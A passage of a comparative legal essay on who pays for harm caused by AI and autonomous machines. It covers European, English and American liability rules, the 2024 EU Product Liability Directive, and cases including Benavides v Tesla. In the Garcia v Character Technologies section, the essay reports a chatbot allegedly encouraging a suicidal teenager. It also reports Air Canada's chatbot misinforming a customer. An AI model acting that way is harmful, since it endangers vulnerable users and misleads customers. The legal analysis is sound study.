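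The Road Traffic Act caps the keeper's liability for an ordinary car at €5 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident and €1 million for property damage. The legislature doubled both caps for accidents caused by automated driving. Ten people who need lifelong care could still exhaust the €10 million. Claims based on fault have no cap, but there may be nobody at fault when software was driving.

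When a driverless lorry hits a car in Germany, the court divides the loss according to how far each vehicle contributed to the accident, counting the inherent risk of operating it. The lorry's keeper can avoid liability by proving that even the greatest care would not have prevented the accident, unless a defect in the lorry or a failure of its equipment caused it. German law is more favourable to the car's owner than Russian law, under which the owner recovers nothing if nobody was at fault.

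Liability for delivery robots is less certain. Section 7 does not generally apply to vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h, but since 2021 this exemption has excluded vehicles with an approved autonomous driving function while they are driving themselves. A pavement robot with that approval probably falls under section 7, but one that runs under a special local permit may not, in which case an injured pedestrian would have to prove fault. The Act does not cover software that reads X-rays or trades shares.

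### France: who keeps a thing that steers itself?

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for damage done by things in their keeping. The drafters of 1804 probably meant this phrase only as an introduction to the rules on animals and collapsing buildings that followed. In 1896 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, used it to compensate the family of a mechanic killed by an exploding boiler on a tugboat. In 1930, in a case about a lorry that ran over a girl, the court held that keepers cannot escape liability by proving they were not at fault. They must prove an external cause they could neither foresee nor prevent, though the victim's carelessness can reduce the award.

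The French rule applies even if the thing that caused the harm was not dangerous or defective. It covers shopping trolleys as well as robots, so French courts do not need to decide whether AI is a source of increased danger. But someone who trips over a parked robot has to show that it was in an abnormal position or condition.

It is less clear who keeps an autonomous machine. Since a 1941 decision about a stolen car, the keeper of a thing has been whoever has its use, direction and control, and courts presume that this is the owner. A delivery firm, for example, uses its robot and sends it to an address, but the software determines how the robot passes a pram. On a strict reading of "control", the firm might not be the keeper, and perhaps nobody would be.

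French courts are unlikely to read the word so strictly. In 1984 the Court of Cassation held that a three-year-old was the keeper of a stick with which he had injured another child's eye. If a three-year-old has enough control over a stick to be its keeper, a company that can recall its robot or switch it off should have enough control to be the robot's keeper.

A court could also divide the keeping of a robot between its deployer and its developer. In 1956, in a case about exploding oxygen cylinders, the Court of Cassation opened the way to treating a carrier as keeper of the cylinders' behaviour and the manufacturer as keeper of their internal structure. Under the same division, the deployer would be liable for how it used the robot and the developer for how it built it. But a trained model's behaviour follows from its structure, so a court could attribute a wrong turn to either behaviour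 or structure. EU law probably prevents victims from using this theory against manufacturers to avoid the rules on defective products.

French scholars disagree about whether software without a body is a "thing". If it is, the deployer of a trading program could be strictly liable to strangers for financial losses because, unlike section 823, French law does not exclude such losses. Courts would probably look for a way to limit liability that broad.

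France has had a separate statute for road accidents since 1985, often called the Badinter law. It applies whenever a motor vehicle is involved in an accident, and the driver or keeper cannot use even force majeure as a defence. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers recover in full for injuries unless their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Those who are under 16, over 70 or severely disabled lose their claim only if they deliberately sought the injury. The statute does not cap damages.

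Injured drivers have less protection, because any fault of their own can reduce or bar their compensation. Nobody in a fully driverless taxi is a driver, so everyone in it should get the stronger protection given to non-drivers. The statute may also cover delivery robots, since French courts have applied it to a ride-on lawnmower.

### Italy's dangerous activities

Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code covers activities that are dangerous by nature or because of the means used. Anyone who causes harm through such an activity is liable unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid it. As with Russia's Article 1079, judges can apply the rule to new dangers, and they have even applied it to the sale of cigarettes. Until 2018, a data protection statute applied it to the processing of personal data, so Italian lawyers already have experience using it for harm caused by software.

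The defence is the main difference from Russian law, under which a careful possessor is still liable. Article 2050 is formally a rule of presumed fault, but Italian courts demand so much that defendants often win only by showing that something outside their control caused the harm. A company with thorough testing, constant monitoring and a reliable off switch could still argue that it had done everything possible. This resembles the defence in the failed Russian bill, but Italian defendants who cause the same harm are jointly and severally liable.

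Article 2054 has a separate rule for vehicles. Drivers are liable unless they prove that they did everything possible to avoid the harm, and owners are generally liable with them. Both are liable for construction defects regardless. The owner of an Italian car would therefore be liable for harm caused by faulty driving software, even if the car had been perfectly maintained.

### Software becomes a product

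The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, no. 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The Hangzhou Internet Court's reasoning that a chatbot is a service, and so outside strict product liability, would fail in the EU.

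Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed printed advice that mistakenly said to leave grated horseradish on her feet for two to five hours instead of minutes. It is uncertain whether a chatbot that gave the same advice would be a defective program or only a source of false information. Treating it as a defective program seems better, because the program produces the advice by running, and the directive's preamble recognises that software can cause damage through its execution.

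A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so the disclaimers that helped the Hangzhou provider would give less protection in Europe.

Strict liability for defects still requires a court to decide how safe the product should have been. The court could compare a driverless car with a careful human driver or with the best rival system, and the directive does not specify which. It provides only that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

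A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. The European Parliament and Council give life-sustaining medical devices as an example, but the rule could matter more for software. Every copy of a version is identical, so one judgment about a robot's braking software could affect every robot running that version.

### Learning, updates and the state of the art

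Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they assess whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The binding articles still require a defect, so this probably means only that unpredictability does not excuse the manufacturer, even though the literal wording would cover all harm a learning machine causes.

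The directive ordinarily lets manufacturers escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market, a defence similar to one in Chinese law. It removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that changes a robot's driving software is therefore liable if the new version is defective.

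The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary one may be liable for the resulting harm. If the delivery firm ignored an available safety update, the manufacturer may not be liable, and the pedestrian would have to sue the firm. In Germany the missed update would be good evidence of the firm's negligence, and in France she could sue the firm as keeper without proving negligence.

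Hacking does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a weakness in the product made it defective. Vietnam's rule on hacked systems, by contrast, depends on fault.

The state-of-the-art defence remains available, so a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant. AI developers will probably rely on this defence often, since there may be no known test that can find a particular failure in a neural network. A court could answer that such networks were well known to fail unpredictably at times, and that the defect lay in releasing the product without safeguards. The relevant period can also include the time when the manufacturer still controls the product. If researchers learn in 2028 how to detect a certain failure, the defence should be much weaker for a robot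 that is still receiving updates.

Member states may abolish this defence, within limits. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists Germany and eight other states as keeping it, some with exceptions, while Finland's bill omits it. A patient in Helsinki might therefore recover damages for an undiscoverable flaw in diagnostic software when a patient in Hamburg would not.

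### Who pays, and for which losses

A victim can sue the manufacturer, a company that puts its own brand on the product, or the maker of a defective component, and they are jointly and severally liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if neither exists in the EU, the company that stored and dispatched the product. A shop that cannot name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month is itself liable, as are some online marketplaces. The EU rules thus give victims a local defendant, whereas Vietnam's AI law requires some foreign providers to have a local contact.

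Neither contracts nor national law can limit what these companies owe the victim. Germany's old statute capped liability for injuries at €85 million. The German chamber of commerce (DIHK) notes in *Product liability extended* that the new rules have no cap, and it expects more litigation.

The list of defendants does not include the deployer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. She does not become a manufacturer, though she remains liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules. A delivery firm that buys its robots is in the same position. But a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, which should include a robotaxi operator running its own driving software. A firm that substantially modifies its robots and puts them back into service may also become a manufacturer.

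Non-commercial open-source software is exempt. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the volunteers who wrote it, is liable for its defects. The Chinese court's exemption for open-source developers depends more on whether they disclosed the risks.

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Pure economic loss (financial loss that does not result from any of these), discrimination and breaches of privacy cannot by themselves support a claim.

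These exclusions matter a great deal for software agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's scoring system cannot claim under the directive either. That applicant and a customer who loses money through an agent would both need a claim in contract or under another national or EU rule.

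### Which states are ready?

Victims will claim under the national statutes that implement the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction moved this date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, unless an update or the system's own learning changes them so much that the law treats them as new.

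Hungary adopted its statute in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. The Bundestag passed Germany's new act on 8 October, and Januschewsky dates its official publication to 27 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes the act as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989.

Other states are late in transposing the directive. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December. In late summer, Italy had a draft and France was still consulting, while Reed Smith found no public progress in Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg or Malta. A victim generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Where it does not, the victim may have to claim damages from the state for missing the deadline.

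### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims against deployers as well as providers, including claims for financial loss and discrimination. The Commission was concerned that victims could not see inside an AI system to prove that someone's carelessness had led to its output, and that courts would handle this problem differently across the 27 member states. The directive would have made evidence easier to obtain and, under certain conditions, let courts presume the causal link. It would not have introduced strict liability, but it would have required the Commission to reconsider that option five years after the rules took effect.

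Industry groups thought that the AI Act and the new product rules made the proposed directive unnecessary, while consumer groups objected that victims would still have to prove fault. The directive would have helped someone wrongly refused a loan through a bank's carelessness, but not a pedestrian injured when everyone had been careful. In February 2025 the Commission, which was trying to reduce regulation generally, announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

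The debate has since revived. In October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) included an interview with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. Jahangir noted that recent incidents with AI agents had raised the issue of harm during testing, before commercial release. The new product directive fits these incidents poorly, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If a test model damaged a company's systems, the company could not claim under the directive anyway, because only natural persons can.

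The European Parliament is divided on whether to bring back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison supports liability for defective AI, which the product directive already provides, but it leaves open whether a careful deployer should pay when nobody can prove a defect.

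### Should operators be strictly liable?

In 2019, the European Commission's Expert Group proposed strict liability for operators of technologies that people use in public spaces and that can typically cause significant harm. It defined the operator as whoever controls the risk and also benefits from the operation. This could be the deployer or a "backend operator", such as a developer that continuously supplies data and updates. If there were both, the one with more control over the risk would be liable.

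In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other losses. The cap for death or injury is a fifth of Germany's limit for automated cars. Bertolini's 2025 study also supports strict liability for high-risk systems.

The best argument for holding deployers strictly liable is that they decide how many robots to put on the street. Fault liability gives them a reason to run each robot carefully, but strict liability also gives them a reason to consider whether adding another robot is worth the accidents it will cause.

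Opponents of strict liability for deployers point out that deployers cannot inspect the models they use, and that manufacturers already face strict liability for defects. A deployer could recover part of the cost from the manufacturer, but would have to prove the defect and would bear the loss if there was none. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems is also a poor guide to which deployers should be strictly liable. It includes recruitment and credit-scoring software, which rarely injures anyone physically, while cars mostly come under other legislation.

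A more serious objection is that strict liability could discourage people from using AI even where it is safer than the alternative. In much of Europe, a hospital is liable for a doctor's missed diagnosis only if the doctor was careless. If the hospital had to pay for every error by diagnostic software, it might keep using doctors even if the software made fewer mistakes. This is a good reason to exclude medical software from strict liability, but it hardly applies to delivery robots and driverless vans, because the human-driven vans they replace are already subject to strict or nearly strict liability in Germany, France and Italy. An EU rule limited to machines that move among the public would add little in France, where their keepers are already strictly liable, but in Germany it would cover robots that fall outside the Road Traffic Act.

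## How do common-law systems reach an answer?

A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot in Manchester or Miami normally has to prove that somebody was careless or that the robot was defective, because neither place has a general rule like France's strict liability for things. Her lawyer has to fit the accident into a tort, a kind of civil wrong that courts have recognised in earlier cases.

English lawyers have hardly any precedents on AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026) sets out how existing law would probably apply to unintended harm. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart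 contracts.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused her a foreseeable kind of harm. The duty is rarely in doubt when a company sends a robot down a pavement. The company might breach it by skipping a brake test or ignoring reports that the robot doesn't detect wheelchairs.

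Developers' liability is less clear. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers the developer of a narrow application, such as software that reads X-rays, likely to be liable for careless work. It considers the developer of a general-purpose model unlikely, in most cases, to be liable for uses the developer could not foresee.

Where a system acts autonomously, the UKJT thinks it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer will be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. How strict this test is depends on how courts define the kind of act. Any developer can foresee that a robot might run into people, but perhaps not that it would mistake a puddle for an open door. English courts tend to define the harm broadly. In *Hughes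 v Lord Advocate* (1963), a workmen's paraffin lamp fell into an Edinburgh manhole and exploded, badly burning a boy. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists developers' potential liability for creating a "source of danger" among the statement's surprises. The phrase sounds like Russian law, but in English negligence law a person who creates a source of danger only has to take reasonable care over it.

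Causation is often the hardest part. The claimant must normally prove that she would not have been hurt but for the defendant's carelessness. Courts sometimes relax this test when several careless parties each contributed to a single harm, and the claimant may then need to prove only that the defendant "materially contributed" to it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this should not apply to AI. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords went further for workers who had developed a fatal cancer from asbestos and could not tell which employer's dust had caused it. Judges have kept that exception narrow. Both rules assume that the defendants were careless, so they don't help a pedestrian who is hurt even though everyone took reasonable care.

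### Is software a product?

A patient injured by a defective robot may not need to prove carelessness. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, based on the EU's 1985 directive, makes producers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. The Act covers the software inside a robot, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks software on its own is unlikely to count as "goods". Since leaving the EU, Britain need not follow the 2024 directive, which covers standalone software, so a patient harmed by a faulty dosing app could have a strict liability claim in Dublin but not in Liverpool. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms for England and Wales, plans to review the Act, including how it treats standalone software.

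American product liability is mostly state law, and judges developed its strict form in the 1960s. A robot that leaves the factory with a cracked sensor is defective no matter how careful the manufacturer was. But software errors are usually design flaws, for which many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. In practice, this test is close to asking whether the designer was careless.

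American courts have also generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. *Garcia v Character Technologies* tested how far that protects the developer of a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google.

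In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the failure to check users' ages. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, and was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

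Courts had already drawn this distinction for social media, where companies also argued that they provided services, according to Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). It works well for a missing age check or an endless feed, but less well for a chatbot whose most dangerous flaw is what it writes. If a model tends to encourage suicidal users because of its training, its words are both expression and a result of its design.

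No higher court reviewed the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant in federal court can't automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties settled in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were secret and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

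### *Benavides v Tesla*

The largest test so far of American product liability for automated driving involves Tesla's Autopilot, an assistance system that still needed a driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

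McGee settled, but the claim against Tesla went to trial. The claimants argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Florida generally uses proportionate liability, so Tesla owed only its own share, about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Expert Institute gives the verdict as $329 million, which includes McGee's share.

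Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

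The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), in which the business federation supports Tesla, points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator and so overriding the system. It argues that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash, and that punishing a manufacturer for adding one safety feature but not three more will discourage it from adding any. Florida law does require courts to judge a design by the knowledge of its time. But since 2017 General Motors had been selling a system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways, so at least two of the three features were feasible.

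The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The court's decision will be only a partial guide for driverless taxis, which have no driver to share the blame. The claim against Tesla depended on how its design affected an inattentive driver, McGee, who bore two-thirds of the blame.

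### Vicarious liability and agency

Vicarious liability makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, so it requires a person who has committed a wrong. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, because an AI is not a legal person. An employer is still vicariously liable if a technician carelessly sends a robot into a crowd.

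Florida has an exception that looks a little like Article 1079. Since 1920, its courts have treated cars as "dangerous instrumentalities" and made owners pay for the negligence of anyone they let drive. Even this rule applies only when a driver is negligent, so it does not obviously cover a car that drives itself.

English law could also make a hospital liable through its "non-delegable" duty to treat patients safely, which means that the hospital remains responsible when it gives the work to someone else. The UKJT's final statement concludes that a hospital would probably be liable if AI caused harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if using the AI was not negligent. This would help patients a great deal, but such duties usually require only that whoever does the work takes care, so judges may have to decide what it means for software to be careless. Teubner's proposal faces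 the same difficulty in Germany.

Common-law judges have found it easier to assign responsibility for chatbots that speak for a business. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation. The Hangzhou chatbot's promise did not bind its developer, but that general-purpose chatbot was discussing a university the developer did not run, while Air Canada's was answering questions about the airline's own fares.

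### Why *Rylands v Fletcher* did not become a rule for machines

English judges narrowed *Rylands v Fletcher*, the reservoir case of 1868, rather than developing it into a general rule on dangerous things. In *Read v Lyons* (1946), a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured an inspector, but the House of Lords rejected her claim because nothing had escaped from the factory's land. Later decisions limited the rule to extraordinary uses of land and excluded personal injury. In 1993 the House of Lords added that Parliament was better placed than judges to create strict liability for especially hazardous operations. A pedestrian hurt by a robot on a public pavement would fail to meet almost all of the rule's requirements.

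American courts kept more of the idea and impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous activities" such as blasting. Under the current Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

Courts decided early that cars were not abnormally dangerous. In 1907 a Georgia court refused to class them with ferocious animals, saying that the thing to fear was "the ferocity of those who drive them". That reason does not apply to a driverless car, but the others still do. Testing and maintenance can reduce the risk, which may already be lower than with a human driver, and driverless cars become less abnormal as more people use them.

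Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has argued since 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, so reasonable care leaves a serious risk, and a victim would struggle to name the precaution a careful developer would have taken. Weil also worries about disasters too large for any developer to pay for, and would add punitive damages in smaller accidents that could have been far worse. If an accident that cost $1 million had one chance in 10,000 of costing $1 trillion, the expected uninsurable loss would be $100 million, and Weil wants the award to reflect it.

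The proposal depends on whether courts define the activity as using AI, which is common, or as training the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies do. The second definition might satisfy the Restatement. The punitive part is harder to accept, because no one can estimate that one-in-10,000 chance with any confidence, and a jury's guess would decide whether the developer owed $10 million or $1 billion.

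Other scholars would compare the machine with a reasonable driver. Ryan Abbott, who advised the UKJT's drafters, argues that once a machine is safer than a person, its maker should be judged under negligence instead of strict liability, so that the law does not discourage the safer choice. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* notes that legislatures have adopted neither strict liability nor a "reasonable computer driver" standard, though some courts have imposed strict liability.

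### American bills

By August 2026, Congress had passed no general law on who pays for harm caused by AI. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two opposing bills, neither of which had got beyond introduction. The RISE Act would give certain developers immunity from civil claims if they met its conditions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court.

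PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, lists the AI LEAD Act's four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the act would displace state law only where the two conflict. It would therefore set a minimum level of protection for victims and leave states free to provide more.

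Other federal bills concern safety. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers of the most advanced models up to $10 million per violation per day for some breaches, but the fines would not compensate anyone harmed. The SELF DRIVE Act would require safety documentation for automated cars and leave liability to the states. Bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Two similar state bills, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026) and the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), classify AI as a product but would hold developers liable only for failing to take reasonable care. If a developer followed industry best practice on testing and disclosed the risks, its product would be presumed not to be defective. Neither bill would make a deployer liable merely for using the product as intended.

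Both bills also appear to contain a drafting mistake. They would require a claimant alleging a bad design to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable uses, when the drafters presumably meant that it had failed to. Maryland's bill would do more for claimants who were even slightly careless themselves. They still recover nothing in negligence under the state's current law, but the bill would only reduce their damages. There is no sign that either bill became law.

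A 2025 Rhode Island bill came closer to Weil's position. It would have made developers of advanced models strictly liable to bystanders when a model did something that would be negligent if a person did it, but it did not pass. Florida legislators considered a bill to protect manufacturers of driver-assistance systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026).

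California has legislated more on this than most jurisdictions. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system there cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Another new law lets people sue operators of companion chatbots that lack the required safeguards. Since July, police have been able to issue notices to manufacturers whose driverless cars break traffic rules. These notices affect permits but provide no compensation.

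### Britain's insurer-pays rule

Parliament has given British victims of self-driving cars a much simpler claim. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays. The victim does not have to prove negligence or a defect, though her own carelessness can reduce the award. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

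In Britain, if the owner of a self-driving car ignored a safety-critical update, the insurer may refuse the owner's own claim but must still pay an injured pedestrian. Vietnam's AI law also has one party pay the victim first and then claim from the developer. The British version is fairer to the party that pays, because an insurer has collected premiums for the risk and can claim from the developer without having a contract with it.

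The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed recommendations by the Law Commissions, adds an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. This entity must have the money and competence to keep the vehicle driving safely, and regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driver's seat is immune from most driving offences while the system is driving. The Act does not make the entity pay victims directly, so an insurer that wants to recover its payout still has to prove negligence or a defect. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

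Neither Act helps someone hit by a warehouse robot or misled by a chatbot. The Law Commission's July 2025 discussion paper on AI raised the possibility that nobody would be liable for some harm, and mentioned legal personality for AI as a radical option without recommending it. The UKJT is more confident that existing law is adequate, but acknowledges that highly autonomous systems and opaque decisions raise the hardest problems.

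### Does case-by-case law work?

Common lawyers often praise their law for adapting without legislation, and *Garcia* supports that claim. A judge applied product liability to a chatbot seven months after the mother sued, whereas Germany took 14 years after the Zeppelin accident to pass a statute on aircraft. But the crash in *Benavides* happened in 2019, and seven years later the parties were still arguing about whether the car was defective. English law has adapted mostly in theory. There are so few judgments that lawyers rely on the UKJT's statement much as German lawyers rely on a scholar's commentary.

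Settlements are one reason for the shortage of judgments. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, the first pedestrian death of its kind. Her family settled within two weeks, so there was no civil ruling. In January 2026, TikTok settled just before a landmark trial over social media addiction, and Snap had settled the week before, according to the Associated Press's *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). A quick settlement is often good for the family, but companies have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the remaining rulings may make the law look more favorable to companies than it is.

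Punitive damages give American companies a reason to fear a trial, particularly where ordinary damages would cost less than fixing the product. English courts, by contrast, award them only in a few situations. Punitive damages also usually require serious misconduct, so they rarely apply when a careful company deploys a dangerous system. The Chamber's complaint that they are unpredictable has some merit, since Tesla may owe $200 million in punitive damages, about $128 million, or nothing, and no manufacturer could have budgeted for that in 2019.

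Private lawsuits can also uncover dangers that regulators have missed. American lawyers often work for a share of the award, a losing claimant seldom pays the other side's legal fees, and claimants can demand internal documents before trial. These arrangements make it practical to sue over a death or a lifelong injury, but few lawyers will spend years on experts and source code to recover $5,000 for a broken wrist. In England, where the loser generally pays much of the winner's costs, even a strong claim against a large developer can be too risky to bring.

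## Who has to prove what, and who holds the evidence?

Whoever has to prove something in court loses if the judge cannot find out what happened. After an accident with an autonomous system, the records that would explain it are usually on a company's computers. Rules of proof can therefore matter as much to an injured person as the choice between fault and strict liability.

Under European law, manufacturers have been strictly liable for product defects since the 1985 directive. Even so, injured people have had trouble gathering evidence, especially as products have become more complex, according to the preamble to the replacement directive, as published by the Council of the European Union. Many who answered the public consultation on the reform saw the burden of proof as an obstacle, according to the law firm CMS.

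### Where each system starts

Article 1064 of the Russian Civil Code presumes that whoever caused the harm was at fault. The victim still has to show that she was hurt, how badly, and that the defendant caused it. Suppose she trips over a parked delivery robot, an accident that strict liability probably doesn't cover. She wins if the delivery firm has lost its records and can't show that it parked the robot carefully.

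In China she would usually lose because of the same gap in the records, since the victim generally has to prove fault. Sun explains that even high-risk medical and financial uses of AI raise the provider's duty of care but don't change the standard of liability. Both countries apply a fault rule to this accident, but the outcome depends on who has to prove fault.

German law also places the initial burden of proof on the victim, but the courts have reversed it for manufacturers. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a farmer whose chickens had died after a vet gave them a faulty vaccine. It held that once a claimant shows that a product was defective when it left the manufacturer and caused the harm, the manufacturer must disprove its own fault. In 1988, after a reused lemonade bottle exploded and injured a child, the court went further and held that a bottler that fails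 to inspect such bottles and record the results may have to prove that the bottle was sound when it left the factory. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that releases an update without keeping its test results. It would not help a victim who sues a delivery firm that merely uses the robot.

Common-law claimants bear the burden of proof throughout, though a judge may infer carelessness from the accident itself. English courts have done this since an 1863 case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. Claimants can also demand the defendant's documents before trial. Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* describes this process in England and Ireland as onerous and expensive, and notes that many other EU states have had only very limited disclosure rules.

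*Benavides v Tesla* shows how access to evidence can help claimants. The car had sent Tesla a record of the crash within minutes, but Tesla told the claimants that it could not find the data. Their expert, whom few claimants could afford, recovered the record from the car's computer, and Tesla then found its copy. Tesla's lawyers admitted that the company had been clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything.

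Rules of proof matter most when software makes or influences a decision and nobody outside the company can reconstruct how. They matter much less when a robot runs someone over in Russia, because everyone can see what caused the injury and the possessor is strictly liable.

### Getting the files in the EU

Article 9 of the EU's new product liability law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires limited disclosure. If a claimant who has gone to court presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. A pedestrian with a medical report and a video of the robot failing to brake should easily meet this test.

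Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. In competition law, where claimants have a similar right, the EU's Court of Justice has allowed national courts to insist on narrowly defined requests and to reject "fishing expeditions", according to Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies the Standard for Accessing Evidence in Competition Damages Cases*. If courts read Article 9 in the same way, the pedestrian may struggle to make her request narrow enough, because she cannot identify log files she has never seen. A sensible judge would let her describe what she needs to know, such as what the robot detected in the ten seconds before the collision. Article 9 also lets the court order the defendant to present its evidence in an easily understood form.

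The right to disclosure under Article 9 covers only claims for defective products, so a pedestrian who sues the delivery firm for carelessness has to rely on national law. A manufacturer can also ask the court to order the claimant to disclose evidence, such as her medical history, if it shows why it needs that evidence.

### When the court presumes a defect or a cause

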